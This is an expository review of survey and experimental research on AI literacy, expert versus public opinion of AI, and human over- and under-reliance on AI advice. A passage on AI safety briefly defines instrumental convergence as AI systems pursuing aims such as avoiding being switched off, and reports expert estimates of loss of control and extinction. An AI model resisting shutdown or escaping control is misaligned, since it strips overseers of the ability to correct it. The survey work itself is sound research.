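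The most knowledgeable people in 2024 therefore resembled the people in Pew's 2026 survey who had heard a lot about AI, and the graduates in Eom and colleagues' survey. All three groups saw more benefit in AI than other people did, and about as much harm. The most knowledgeable may have soured on AI since 2024, as the public has, but that would be a change in what knowledgeable people think rather than a result of more people becoming knowledgeable.

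The poll doesn't fully support the second half of the headline either. In it, 52% told Gallup that AI does equal amounts of harm and good to society. Americans were also using chatbots more than before. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reported in March that use was rising while opinions worsened, but it made no claim about learning.

Wilkins could have reported that more Americans feel informed about AI than in 2024 and that more think it harmful than in 2025. The steepest change was among adults under 30, where the share seeing more harm rose from 36% to 47% in a year. The share of them who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% over the same year.

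## Surveys of AI researchers, software developers and scientists

National polls include very few people who build or research AI. Those people know far more about AI than most respondents, so if knowledge leads to enthusiasm, they should be especially enthusiastic. On the whole they are, but they share many of the public's worries, and a large minority see a real chance of catastrophe.

### American experts and the American public

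For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked 1,013 U.S.-based AI experts and 5,410 American adults many of the same questions between August and October 2024.

| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will be bad for the US over the next 20 years | 15% | 35% |
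| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Want more control over AI in their own lives | 57% | 55% |
| Worry more about too little regulation than too much | 56% | about 60% |
| Have little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

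The experts were far more hopeful about AI's effects, but the two groups gave almost the same answers about control, regulation and companies. These views are compatible, since an engineer who expects AI to improve medical diagnosis can still want a regulator to test the software before hospitals buy it.

Sixteen percent of the public and 6% of experts were unsure how AI would affect the US, but this difference explains little of the gap in optimism. Among people with an opinion, 60% of experts and 20% of the public expected AI to be good for the country.

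The gap between experts and the public also depends on the kind of harm. In both groups, 55% were extremely or very concerned about biased decisions by AI. Slightly more experts than members of the public had this level of concern about people getting inaccurate information (70% versus 66%). But far fewer experts had it about job losses (25% versus 56%) or about people losing their connection with one another (37% versus 57%).

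The experts were less hopeful than the public about truck drivers' jobs, however. Of the experts, 62% expected AI to leave fewer of these jobs, compared with 33% of the public. They were also more likely to say that the AI of 2024 would drive people around better than a professional (51%, compared with 19% of the public). Someone who thinks more highly of AI's abilities has more reason to expect it to replace people, so knowing what AI can do could make a person more worried about some jobs and less worried about others.

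McClain and colleagues found their experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 or 2024, then looking up their email addresses. Those who confirmed that they lived in the United States and worked on AI could take part. Nobody has a reliable count of AI experts by age, gender or employer, so the researchers couldn't weight the experts' answers as they did the public's, and the results describe only the experts who replied.

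The conferences covered business, policy, social science and ethics as well as technical research, so some of the "experts" may know a lot about how AI affects hiring but be unable to train a model. This makes the survey good evidence of what people who work on AI think, but weaker evidence of how technical knowledge affects opinions.

### Male and female experts

The experts' views differed most visibly by gender. Among the men, 63% expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36% of the women. The men were also more likely to expect to benefit personally (81% vs. 64%) and to be more excited than concerned (53% vs. 30%). The gender gap in expectations for the country was smaller among the public, at ten points (22% of men vs. 12% of women).

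These figures imply that about three-quarters of the experts were men. If half the experts had been women, the share expecting AI to be good for the country would have been about 50% instead of 56%. The high share of men therefore explains little of the difference between experts and the public. Even the female experts were more hopeful than men in the general public.

Still, people who work on AI can draw different conclusions about it. Some of the largest differences between male and female experts were in how much they worried about the misuse of personal data, bias and inaccurate information, while their concern about job losses was similar. Among the female experts, 27% thought that AI's designers took women's perspectives into account at least somewhat well, compared with 50% of the men. Part of the gap may therefore come from different views about who AI is built for, which a test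 of machine learning knowledge wouldn't measure.

### Career choice and financial interest

Experts may be hopeful about AI because of what they have learned, or they may have been hopeful before they entered the field. A student who thinks AI will do great harm is less likely to spend a career building it, so surveys of experts may miss many sceptics. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to measure people's views before they chose a career and again several years later.

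Experts also have more to gain from AI. Three-quarters of the American experts expected it to benefit them personally, and many of them presumably earn their living from it. For *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 76 AI practitioners from academia and industry and 212 members of the public. Among the practitioners, 31% thought companies should be able to train AI on copyrighted material without the owner's explicit consent, compared with 4% of the public. Loakman and Lin point out that easier access to data could help practitioners' careers, while many other people see AI as a threat to their jobs. Still, 64% of practitioners opposed training without consent.

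In the American survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The difference was much smaller for confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI (56% vs. 48%). If company employees were just more optimistic in general, the two differences should have been closer in size. Possible explanations include company employees' loyalty, financial interest or better knowledge of what companies do, and a tendency for researchers who distrust companies to stay at universities.

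The identity account also predicts this kind of pattern, with employers rather than political parties as the groups. But under that account, disagreement should grow with knowledge, and the published comparison doesn't show whether the best-informed university and company researchers disagreed the most.

Experts may also be more optimistic because chatbots have been more useful to them. Almost all the experts (98%) had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public. Among users, 61% of experts and 33% of the public found them extremely or very helpful. Experts may be better at using chatbots, or may do more of the tasks that chatbots do well, such as writing code. In either case, they would have good evidence that AI is useful to them, but not that it is equally useful to a nurse or a bricklayer.

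### Practitioners who use AI and doubt it

The practitioners in Loakman and Lin's survey were much more pessimistic about AI than the American experts. Of the practitioners, 46% thought AI's current effect on society was negative, and 51% expected its future effect to be negative. Among the public, the figures were 83% and 77%.

Different recruitment may explain part of the contrast with the American survey. Loakman and Lin reached people through university mailing lists, industry contacts, social media, Reddit and a website where people fill in each other's surveys. Most respondents were European, and they answered in 2025, a year after the American experts. Even a random sample of 76 practitioners would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The survey therefore supports the finding that practitioners are more positive than the public, but it doesn't reliably measure how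 positive either group is.

The survey may also exaggerate the gap. Loakman and Lin removed practitioners who rated their own general or technical knowledge of AI below 3 out of 5, which cut the group from 102 to 76. People who rate their knowledge highly tend to trust AI more, so the filter may have removed some of the more sceptical practitioners.

Working in technology didn't seem to be enough to make people positive about AI. About 30% of the public sample, or roughly 64 people, worked in technology outside AI, and their answers didn't differ significantly from those of the rest of the public sample. The group was too small to rule out a moderate difference, but the result suggests that software developers who don't work on AI may see it more as the public does than as AI researchers do.

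Practitioners used AI heavily despite their doubts. Most used chatbots and specialized coding tools at work, whereas fewer than 30% of the public used any one kind of AI in work or study. Among people who did use AI at work, 55% of practitioners and 43% of the public did so without their employer's endorsement or recommendation. Both groups still thought AI did the most harm to the reliability of information. Similarly, nearly all the American experts had used chatbots, but most worried about inaccurate information.

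People can use AI heavily without trusting it much when its mistakes are easy to catch. A developer can ask a chatbot for a function, test it and throw it away if it fails, which saves time even if the first answer isn't always right. Someone who asks the same chatbot about a tax rule may have no quick way to check the answer, so relying on it as often as the developer does would be riskier.

Loakman and Lin's results also challenge the demystification account. Among practitioners, 32% strongly denied that AI can be creative, compared with 74% of the public. If understanding AI made it seem less wondrous, practitioners should have been more likely to deny this. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may count any new combination of ideas as creative, while other people also expect intention or lived experience. Practitioners could hold that view without feeling any awe, so the result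 isn't a direct test of the account. But it shows that people who know how AI works may credit it with more human-sounding abilities than other people do.

### How experts and the public weigh risks and benefits

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 119 academic AI experts, mostly in Germany, and 1,100 members of the German public. It asked about 71 specific developments, such as AI driving cars or making political decisions, so respondents did not have to decide which uses to consider, as they do when asked whether AI in general is good or bad. Each person rated 15 randomly chosen developments on how likely they were within ten years, how risky they were for that person, how useful they were and whether they would be good or bad overall.

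Brauner and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to 100. On average, the experts thought the developments more likely than the public did (25 vs. 13), less risky (19 vs. 35) and more useful (15 vs. −5). The experts' overall verdict was slightly negative (−4), but less so than the public's (−20). The developments included AI destroying humanity, so a negative average doesn't mean the experts disliked AI as a whole.

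| Development within ten years | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Personal risk: experts | Personal risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI drives cars independently | 60 | 69 | −11 | 36 |
| AI decides on medical treatments | 47 | 30 | 13 | 46 |
| AI destroys many jobs | 57 | 46 | 46 | 49 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| AI destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
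| AI favours certain groups of people | 67 | 13 | 62 | 38 |
| AI writes news independently | 81 | 56 | 70 | 50 |
| Criminals misuse AI | 91 | 68 | 78 | 68 |

The experts were less worried than the public about self-driving cars and medical decisions, but they rated several social harms as more likely and riskier. They were much surer that AI would favour certain groups of people, and saw more personal risk in that. They also saw more risk in surveillance of public places (62 vs. 46 for the public) and in AI dividing society (58 vs. 47).

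Only about 25 experts rated each development, and their ratings varied so much that an expert average could be off by about 25 points in either direction. Smaller differences, such as the ten-point gap in the risk from criminals, could therefore easily be due to chance. The 54-point gap in how likely people thought it was that AI would favour certain groups is too large to dismiss as chance.

Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts also give risk less weight when they form an overall opinion. They fitted an equation to each group's average ratings, here with each scale running from −1 to 1:

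- Experts: overall value = −0.10 − 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × benefit
- Public: overall value = −0.04 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit

Benefit counted about three times as much as risk among the experts, and about twice as much among the public. But the experts viewed AI more favorably because they saw less risk and more benefit in it, not because they weighed the two differently. Putting the public's average ratings for risk (0.35) and benefit (−0.05) into the experts' equation gives an overall value of −0.20, the same as the public's own rating. If the experts had seen as much risk and as little benefit as the public, they would on average have disliked these developments just as much.

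The difference in weights also depends on the method. The equations above compare people. When Brauner and colleagues compared the 71 developments instead, the weight on risk was almost the same for experts (−0.48) and the public (−0.50).

The comparison has other weaknesses. Brauner and colleagues contacted about 450 researchers, many through their own networks, and encouraged them to pass the survey on. More than half of the resulting expert sample described their knowledge of AI as basic or "well-informed" rather than expert. The expert sample was also younger than the public sample (median age 36.5 vs. 51) and mostly male, and the main comparisons didn't control for age or gender. Since men tend to be more positive about AI, part of the gap probably reflects gender rather than expertise.

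### Expert opinion on catastrophe

AI researchers have long been optimistic on average. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) surveyed 296 machine-learning researchers in 2019, and they mostly expected advances in AI to be good for humanity. A much larger survey in 2023 showed that optimists can still see a serious chance of disaster.

In autumn 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It asked about the long-run effects of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. About two-thirds (68%) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, at least a 5% chance. Someone who gave a good future an 80% chance and extinction a 10% chance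 would count as an optimist, but would probably also want governments to take the danger very seriously.

Grace and colleagues also asked directly about extinction. Different respondents saw different versions of the question, but each version covered both extinction and a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

| What would cause it | Respondents | Median probability | Mean probability |
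|---|---|---|---|
| Future advances in AI | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Humans' inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future advances in AI, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second cause is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable. People still gave it a higher probability, presumably because the wording brought a particular kind of disaster to mind. Grace and colleagues mention another study where wording had an even larger effect, with college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differing by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked.

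Researchers' forecasts of progress were unstable too. In the 2022 survey, they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060, but in the 2023 survey the year was 2047. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2116. Professional interest in AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting, and forecasts from outside the field have also been wrong. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted in 2021.

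The 5% and 10% figures are therefore poor measurements of the danger, but they are better evidence that by 2023 some people who understood the technology were also concerned about extinction. Only 15% of the researchers invited took part, but the invitations gave little hint of the subject, and Grace and colleagues checked and found no sign that nonresponse had greatly affected the results.

### Knowing about AI and knowing about AI safety

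Grace and colleagues reported that participants who had thought more about the risks of AI gave higher probabilities of disaster. This could mean that the arguments are persuasive, or that worried people spend more time on them. Field (2025) examined this more closely in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by asking 111 AI experts how familiar they were with particular ideas from AI safety research.

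Although 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. Almost all the experts were familiar with logistic regression, a basic statistical method. Evidently, an AI researcher can know a lot about building AI systems without having studied the arguments about how they might escape control.

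Field found that experts who knew less about AI safety concepts worried less, and suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The evidence is weaker than Field's description of a strong link implies. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, so the two share about 5% of their variation. Among experts familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans), 15% agreed that people can always switch off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the other experts, but that 15% was only three or four people.

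A few safety researchers may account for much of the correlation. Their average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated these statements. They rated the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated at 1.57 out of 5, while the other experts averaged about 3.3. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 86 respondents. If there were 86, and the seven scored 2.5 points higher than the others on a familiarity scale with a standard deviation of 1.3, they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference among the other 79.

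Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the study. People who apply for a fellowship in AI safety are usually already worried about AI, and they learn the field's vocabulary there. Career choice therefore makes causes hard to identify here too, although safety research attracts people who are worried about AI, while AI research in general attracts people who are hopeful about it.

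Field also asked about four ideas from ordinary machine learning, and the most concerned experts were slightly less familiar with them. If that holds more widely, people who know more about building AI may worry a little less, while people who know more about AI safety worry more. A single score for AI literacy could then hide both patterns.

Expert opinion may have become more cautious since these surveys. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey, reported in November 2026, in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. In 2023, only 35% of the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% chose faster progress. The two questions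 differ, so the figures don't measure a trend precisely.

Some prominent researchers have also become more alarmed. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Statements by well-known individuals don't show what most researchers think. But if the field as a whole has become more worried, that would be because of what AI systems can now do, not because researchers lack technical knowledge.

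### Whether the public overrates the risks

Many researchers believe that the gap between experts and the public exists because people who don't understand AI overrate its dangers. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 55% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. The German results give this view some support, because the public thought it far more likely than the experts did that AI would become conscious or escape human control within ten years.

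Yet the researchers' answers make it hard to dismiss the public's fears. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of Americans polled in September saw a moderate risk. A researcher who put the chance of extinction at 5% might call that moderate, or even high, given what is at stake, while someone else might call a 40% chance moderate. Without numbers, it's impossible to tell whether the two disagree.

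Rating scales cause a similar problem. The German experts' average of −76 for AI destroying humanity within ten years may be consistent with the 5% median in the survey by Grace and colleagues, even though the two seem to conflict. Someone who believed in a 5% chance would probably choose the lowest or second-lowest of the six points on the German scale, as would someone who thought the chance was one in a million. The scale therefore can't distinguish a remote possibility from a risk that would justify large precautions.

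Another explanation is that experts underrate the dangers because the field attracts and rewards optimists. The surveys are compatible with this but can't establish it. In other fields, experts don't always worry less than the public. Brauner and colleagues cite research in which health experts considered smoking and obesity greater risks than the public did. AI experts' greater worry about bias and surveillance is also hard to explain if their interests led them to play down every harm.

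AI experts may also be judging matters outside their expertise. Knowing how a language model works helps someone judge whether it could do an accountant's routine work, but whether accountants then lose their jobs also depends on employers, clients and the law. An economist or an accountant might be better placed to predict job losses.

To some extent, the two groups may be answering different questions. Asked whether AI will benefit them personally, a machine-learning researcher and a call centre worker can give opposite answers and both be right. Even when asked about the whole country, people may think of lives like their own. This would explain why the American experts and the public agreed about misinformation and bias, which can affect almost anyone, but not about job losses, which threaten some people much more than others. It wouldn't explain why they also disagreed about whether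 AI could already drive better than a person, because the answer to that question is the same for everyone.

Surveys could separate these explanations by asking both groups for predictions that can be checked later, such as how many Americans will work as truck drivers in 2030 or how many people self-driving cars will kill per billion miles. If experts' predictions proved more accurate, their calm about those risks would deserve more weight. If both groups predicted the same future but differed on whether they wanted it, that would suggest different interests or values, which learning about AI might not change.

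## Experiments on how people use advice from AI

Most of the evidence so far concerns what people say about AI, and people don't always act on what they say. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more trust in an AI system followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was only moderate (*r* = 0.43), with stated trust accounting for about 18% of the variation in how far people followed the AI. Participants who reported more trust also used the underlying evidence less (*r* = −0.29), though it might have helped them notice when the AI was wrong.

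Many experiments measure reliance directly. A participant answers a question, sees the AI's advice and then decides whether to change the answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common scores, neither of which depends on whether the advice was right. The switch fraction is how often people change their answer to the AI's. The weight of advice, used for numerical answers, is how far people move toward the AI's estimate. Someone who guesses that a photo shows 100 people, learns that the AI counted 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway, so the weight of advice is 0.5.

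### Over-reliance and under-reliance in numbers

Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Two users, Ana and Ben, each accept 70 of its answers. Ana can usually tell when the system is wrong, but Ben can't, and he accepts 70% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 68 | 56 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 2 | 14 |
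| Over-reliance (share of wrong answers accepted) | 10% | 70% |
| Under-reliance (share of right answers rejected) | 15% | 30% |
| Final answers that are correct | 86 | 62 |

The last row is calculated as if anyone who rejects a "yes" answers "no", and vice versa. Ana has 68 + 18 = 86 correct answers and Ben has 56 + 6 = 62. A study that counted only acceptances would find no difference between them.

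Ben would do better to accept everything, which would give him 80 correct answers. Accepting 80% of the system's answers at random, to match its accuracy, would help less, because he would get only 64 + 4 = 68 right. Knowing how often a system is right therefore isn't enough to do better than the system. A user has to know which answers are wrong, as Ana often does. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition of appropriate reliance that requires this ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

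Ana might have this ability because she knows the subject of the questions, which is domain expertise, or because she knows what kinds of mistakes such systems make, which is part of AI literacy.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Research on reliance began well before chatbots, with simpler forecasting software. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to bet on it, even if they had seen it outperform a person. They called this algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite, algorithm appreciation. Their participants gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

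The two findings are compatible. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants lost confidence in the algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. People who know only that a computer produced an estimate may expect it to be nearly perfect, and then trust it less when it isn't.

Logg and colleagues also found that professionals who regularly make forecasts relied less on algorithmic advice than other people did, which made them less accurate. In the terms of the example above, they under-relied on the advice. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) cites this work as evidence that appreciation fades among people with high domain expertise. But these professionals were experts in forecasting, so the result doesn't show how people who know a lot about algorithms would behave.

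People can also dislike the idea of advice from AI but like the advice itself. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed 142 people health information written by professionals or by a language model, and sometimes labelled it with the wrong source. Participants trusted the information less when it was labelled as coming from AI, but they trusted the language model's text more than the professionals'.

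### Reliance that rises and then falls

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people's reliance on AI advice varies with their background in AI. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Japan, decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some of its features hidden. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. A random draw decided whether the recommendation was right.

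Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's AI background from 0 to 1. A two-question quiz made up a fifth of the score. The rest was self-reported, with two-fifths for familiarity (how people had heard about AI) and two-fifths for experience (programming and using applications they recognized as AI). The table shows the predicted share of answers that people changed after advice from AI.

| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
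|---|---|---|---|
| Overall AI background | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Quiz | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |

Horowitz and Kahn explain this shape with a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate themselves the most. On their account, people who know nothing about AI are suspicious of it. People who know a little think they understand it but don't know where it fails, so they follow its advice too readily. People who know a lot rely on it more selectively.

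The evidence for the fall is weaker than the evidence for the rise. To allow for a curve, Horowitz and Kahn included both the background score (*x*) and its square in their model of the odds of changing an answer:

change in log-odds = 1.289*x* − 1.547*x*²

This expression is largest when *x* is about 0.42. The average person scored 0.23, so in the model most people are on the rising part of the curve, where more background goes with more reliance. Without the model's controls, the peak is closer to the average. The 16% figure is the model's prediction for a score of 1, but nobody scored above 0.86. At 0.86 the prediction is about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. On the quiz, only 25 of the 9,000 people got full marks, so the right-hand end of the quiz curve is based on very few people.

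Changing an answer also doesn't by itself show over-reliance, because the change helps when the first answer was wrong and the advice is right. The results for people who did badly in the practice rounds are more useful. Among those who knew least about AI, only around half of the changes they made on an algorithm's advice were improvements. The share rose to nearly 70% among those who knew most, which fits the calibration account.

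Another problem is that most participants could barely do the task. They got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5. Some may have found it hard, and others may not have been trying. Careless responding could produce the hump, because people who click at random tend to get middling scores on any scale and would change about half of their answers. If attentive people changed 20% of their answers regardless of background, and one in six middling scorers was careless, the rate among middling scorers would be 25%. This is conjecture, but it's a reason to be cautious about differences of a few percentage points.

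### West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants in the original experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets had more AI background (0.41 vs. 0.25) and scored about twice as high on the quiz.

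The cadets were also less likely to follow wrong advice. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could work out the right answer, the model's predicted rate of following it was 8% for the cadets and 18% for the comparison group. The real gap may be larger, because wrong advice can't mislead someone whose first answer is already wrong, and the comparison group got only 52% of the practice rounds right, compared with 77% for the cadets. If each group was as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, wrong advice overturned about 11% of the cadets' correct first answers and 35% of the comparison group's.

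Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected right advice about equally often, in 44% and 45% of the rounds with AI advice. This probably isn't a good measure of under-reliance, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. Someone who was right from the start and kept the answer would then count as having rejected the advice. The 702 people in the comparison group played five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which makes roughly 1,580 rounds with advice, and the analysis covers 1,592.

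Greater AI background doesn't seem to explain why the cadets did better. When Kahn and colleagues included both cadet status and AI background in one model, cadets had about 60% lower odds of following wrong advice, while AI background made no clear difference. They think the cadets' training in high-stakes decisions and in working with AI may be responsible, but say they can't prove it. The cadets also received course credit, probably tried harder, and answered three years after the comparison group, when chatbots had become familiar.

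The cadets did consider how reliable their adviser was supposed to be. They changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested and 4.6% when it was still being tested. The comparison group changed almost the same share in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). People who ignore information about a system's reliability can't match their reliance to its accuracy.

### Misjudging one's own performance

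People who work with AI also have to judge how good the joint result is. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) tested this judgment with 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants had to send ChatGPT at least one message about each problem before answering. At the end, they estimated how many they had got right. The second study added a bonus for accurate estimates and a group that worked without AI.

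| Group | People | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT | 246 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT | 245 | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Study 2, without AI | 207 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

ChatGPT raised people's scores by more than three points. However, it averaged 13.65 by itself, so the participants would have done slightly better by accepting all its answers. On average, like Ben and unlike Ana, they could not tell right answers from wrong ones well enough to improve on the system.

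The second study doesn't support the headline of Aalto University's announcement, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, because people without AI overestimated their scores just as much. The headline fits the first study better, which compared its participants with an earlier sample of 3,543 people who had worked without AI and overestimated themselves less. But the second study's own comparison group is more convincing, because it had the same instructions and incentive as the people who used AI.

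People don't always overestimate themselves after using AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment in which 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test. On average they did better than they had predicted, whether or not they had used AI earlier, and the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance.

Fernandes and colleagues also asked people to rate their own AI literacy on 31 statements covering technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use of AI. People who rated their technical understanding higher overestimated their scores more (*r* = 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second). The correlations for the other two ratings were weaker, from 0.05 to 0.14. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, told Aalto University that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence".

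That conclusion is too strong. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation, and the researchers warn that self-reported literacy may be inflated. Shared-method bias could produce a link this weak, because people who rate themselves highly on everything would claim both a good understanding of AI and a good score on the logic problems. Self-rated technical understanding had practically no relation to the actual score (*r* = −0.06 and −0.04). The study shows that people who feel knowledgeable about AI are not better at using it on these problems, and are a little more likely to think they did well.

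*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found a similar pattern in people who used a chatbot to look up information. When the chatbot's first answer was wrong, people who trusted it more, or who rated their own familiarity higher, were less likely to end up with the right answer, while people with more digital literacy were more likely to do so. Trust helped when the chatbot was right. Because the effect of trust depends on the system's accuracy, a study needs to include both right and wrong advice.

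Fernandes and colleagues also concluded that AI removed the Dunning-Kruger effect. Without AI, the weakest performers were especially poor judges of their own scores. With ChatGPT, most scores clustered around 14, and the researchers could model the data without assuming that weak performers judged themselves less accurately. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) offers a reason. People can normally judge their skill partly by the quality of their work, but with AI a beginner can produce work that looks like an expert's. If so, AI literacy courses may need to teach people how to check a result, because feeling that they did well is a poor guide to whether they did.

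### Doctors who receive right and wrong advice

Gaube and colleagues tested whether domain expertise protects people from bad advice. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training than radiologists in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients from chest X-rays and short case notes, along with a suggested diagnosis that was right for six patients and wrong for two. Human experts had prepared all the suggestions, but half the doctors believed they came from an AI system called CHEST-AI and the other half from an experienced radiologist.

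Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought it came from AI, while the other doctors' ratings didn't differ significantly. Yet labeling the advice as AI made no significant difference to either group's diagnoses. A survey of the radiologists would have found algorithm aversion that didn't show in their decisions.

The published figures can be converted into rates of over-reliance and under-reliance.

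| | Radiologists | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted both wrong diagnoses | 28% | 42% |
| Accepted neither | 28% | 17% |
| Over-reliance (wrong diagnoses accepted) | about 50% | about 62% |
| Under-reliance (right diagnoses rejected) | about 10% | about 25% |

The radiologists accepted more of the right diagnoses and rejected more of the wrong ones, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more stubborn. Even so, they accepted half of the wrong diagnoses.

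Gaube and colleagues found that none of the personal characteristics they measured, including self-reported knowledge of AI, attitude toward AI and years of practice, predicted who would accept wrong advice. This is weak evidence that these characteristics don't matter, because each doctor saw only two wrong diagnoses. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of accepting each one, a quarter would accept both and a quarter would accept neither, which is close to what happened. The doctors who accepted both may have been unlucky or received the wrong advice on harder cases, and may not have been especially gullible.

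*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience mattered more. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
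|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced group was more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but it still got more than half of the mammograms wrong.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI advice more often, and that people defer to AI more when its answers are harder to check. That would help explain why expertise protects people, because a specialist can check an X-ray diagnosis against the image in a way a newcomer can't. The same readiness to follow advice can also help less expert doctors when the advice is correct, as *Non-task expert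 physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports.

### Trials with language models

The main danger in the X-ray and mammogram experiments was too much reliance on AI, but early trials of language models in medicine suggested that doctors can also rely on it too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomized trial published in 2024, in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those who could use a language model scored 76%, while those with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without access to it. Doctors with access could therefore have scored much higher by following the model more closely.

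A later trial of GPT-4 in patient care tasks found a modest improvement in doctors' performance, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomized study from 2026. The 2026 study tested a system that listened to simulated consultations and made suggestions while the doctor was still questioning the patient. It also reports signs of over-reliance. Doctors can therefore ignore a language model in one setting and follow it too readily in another, perhaps depending on whether they have to consult it or it offers suggestions unasked.

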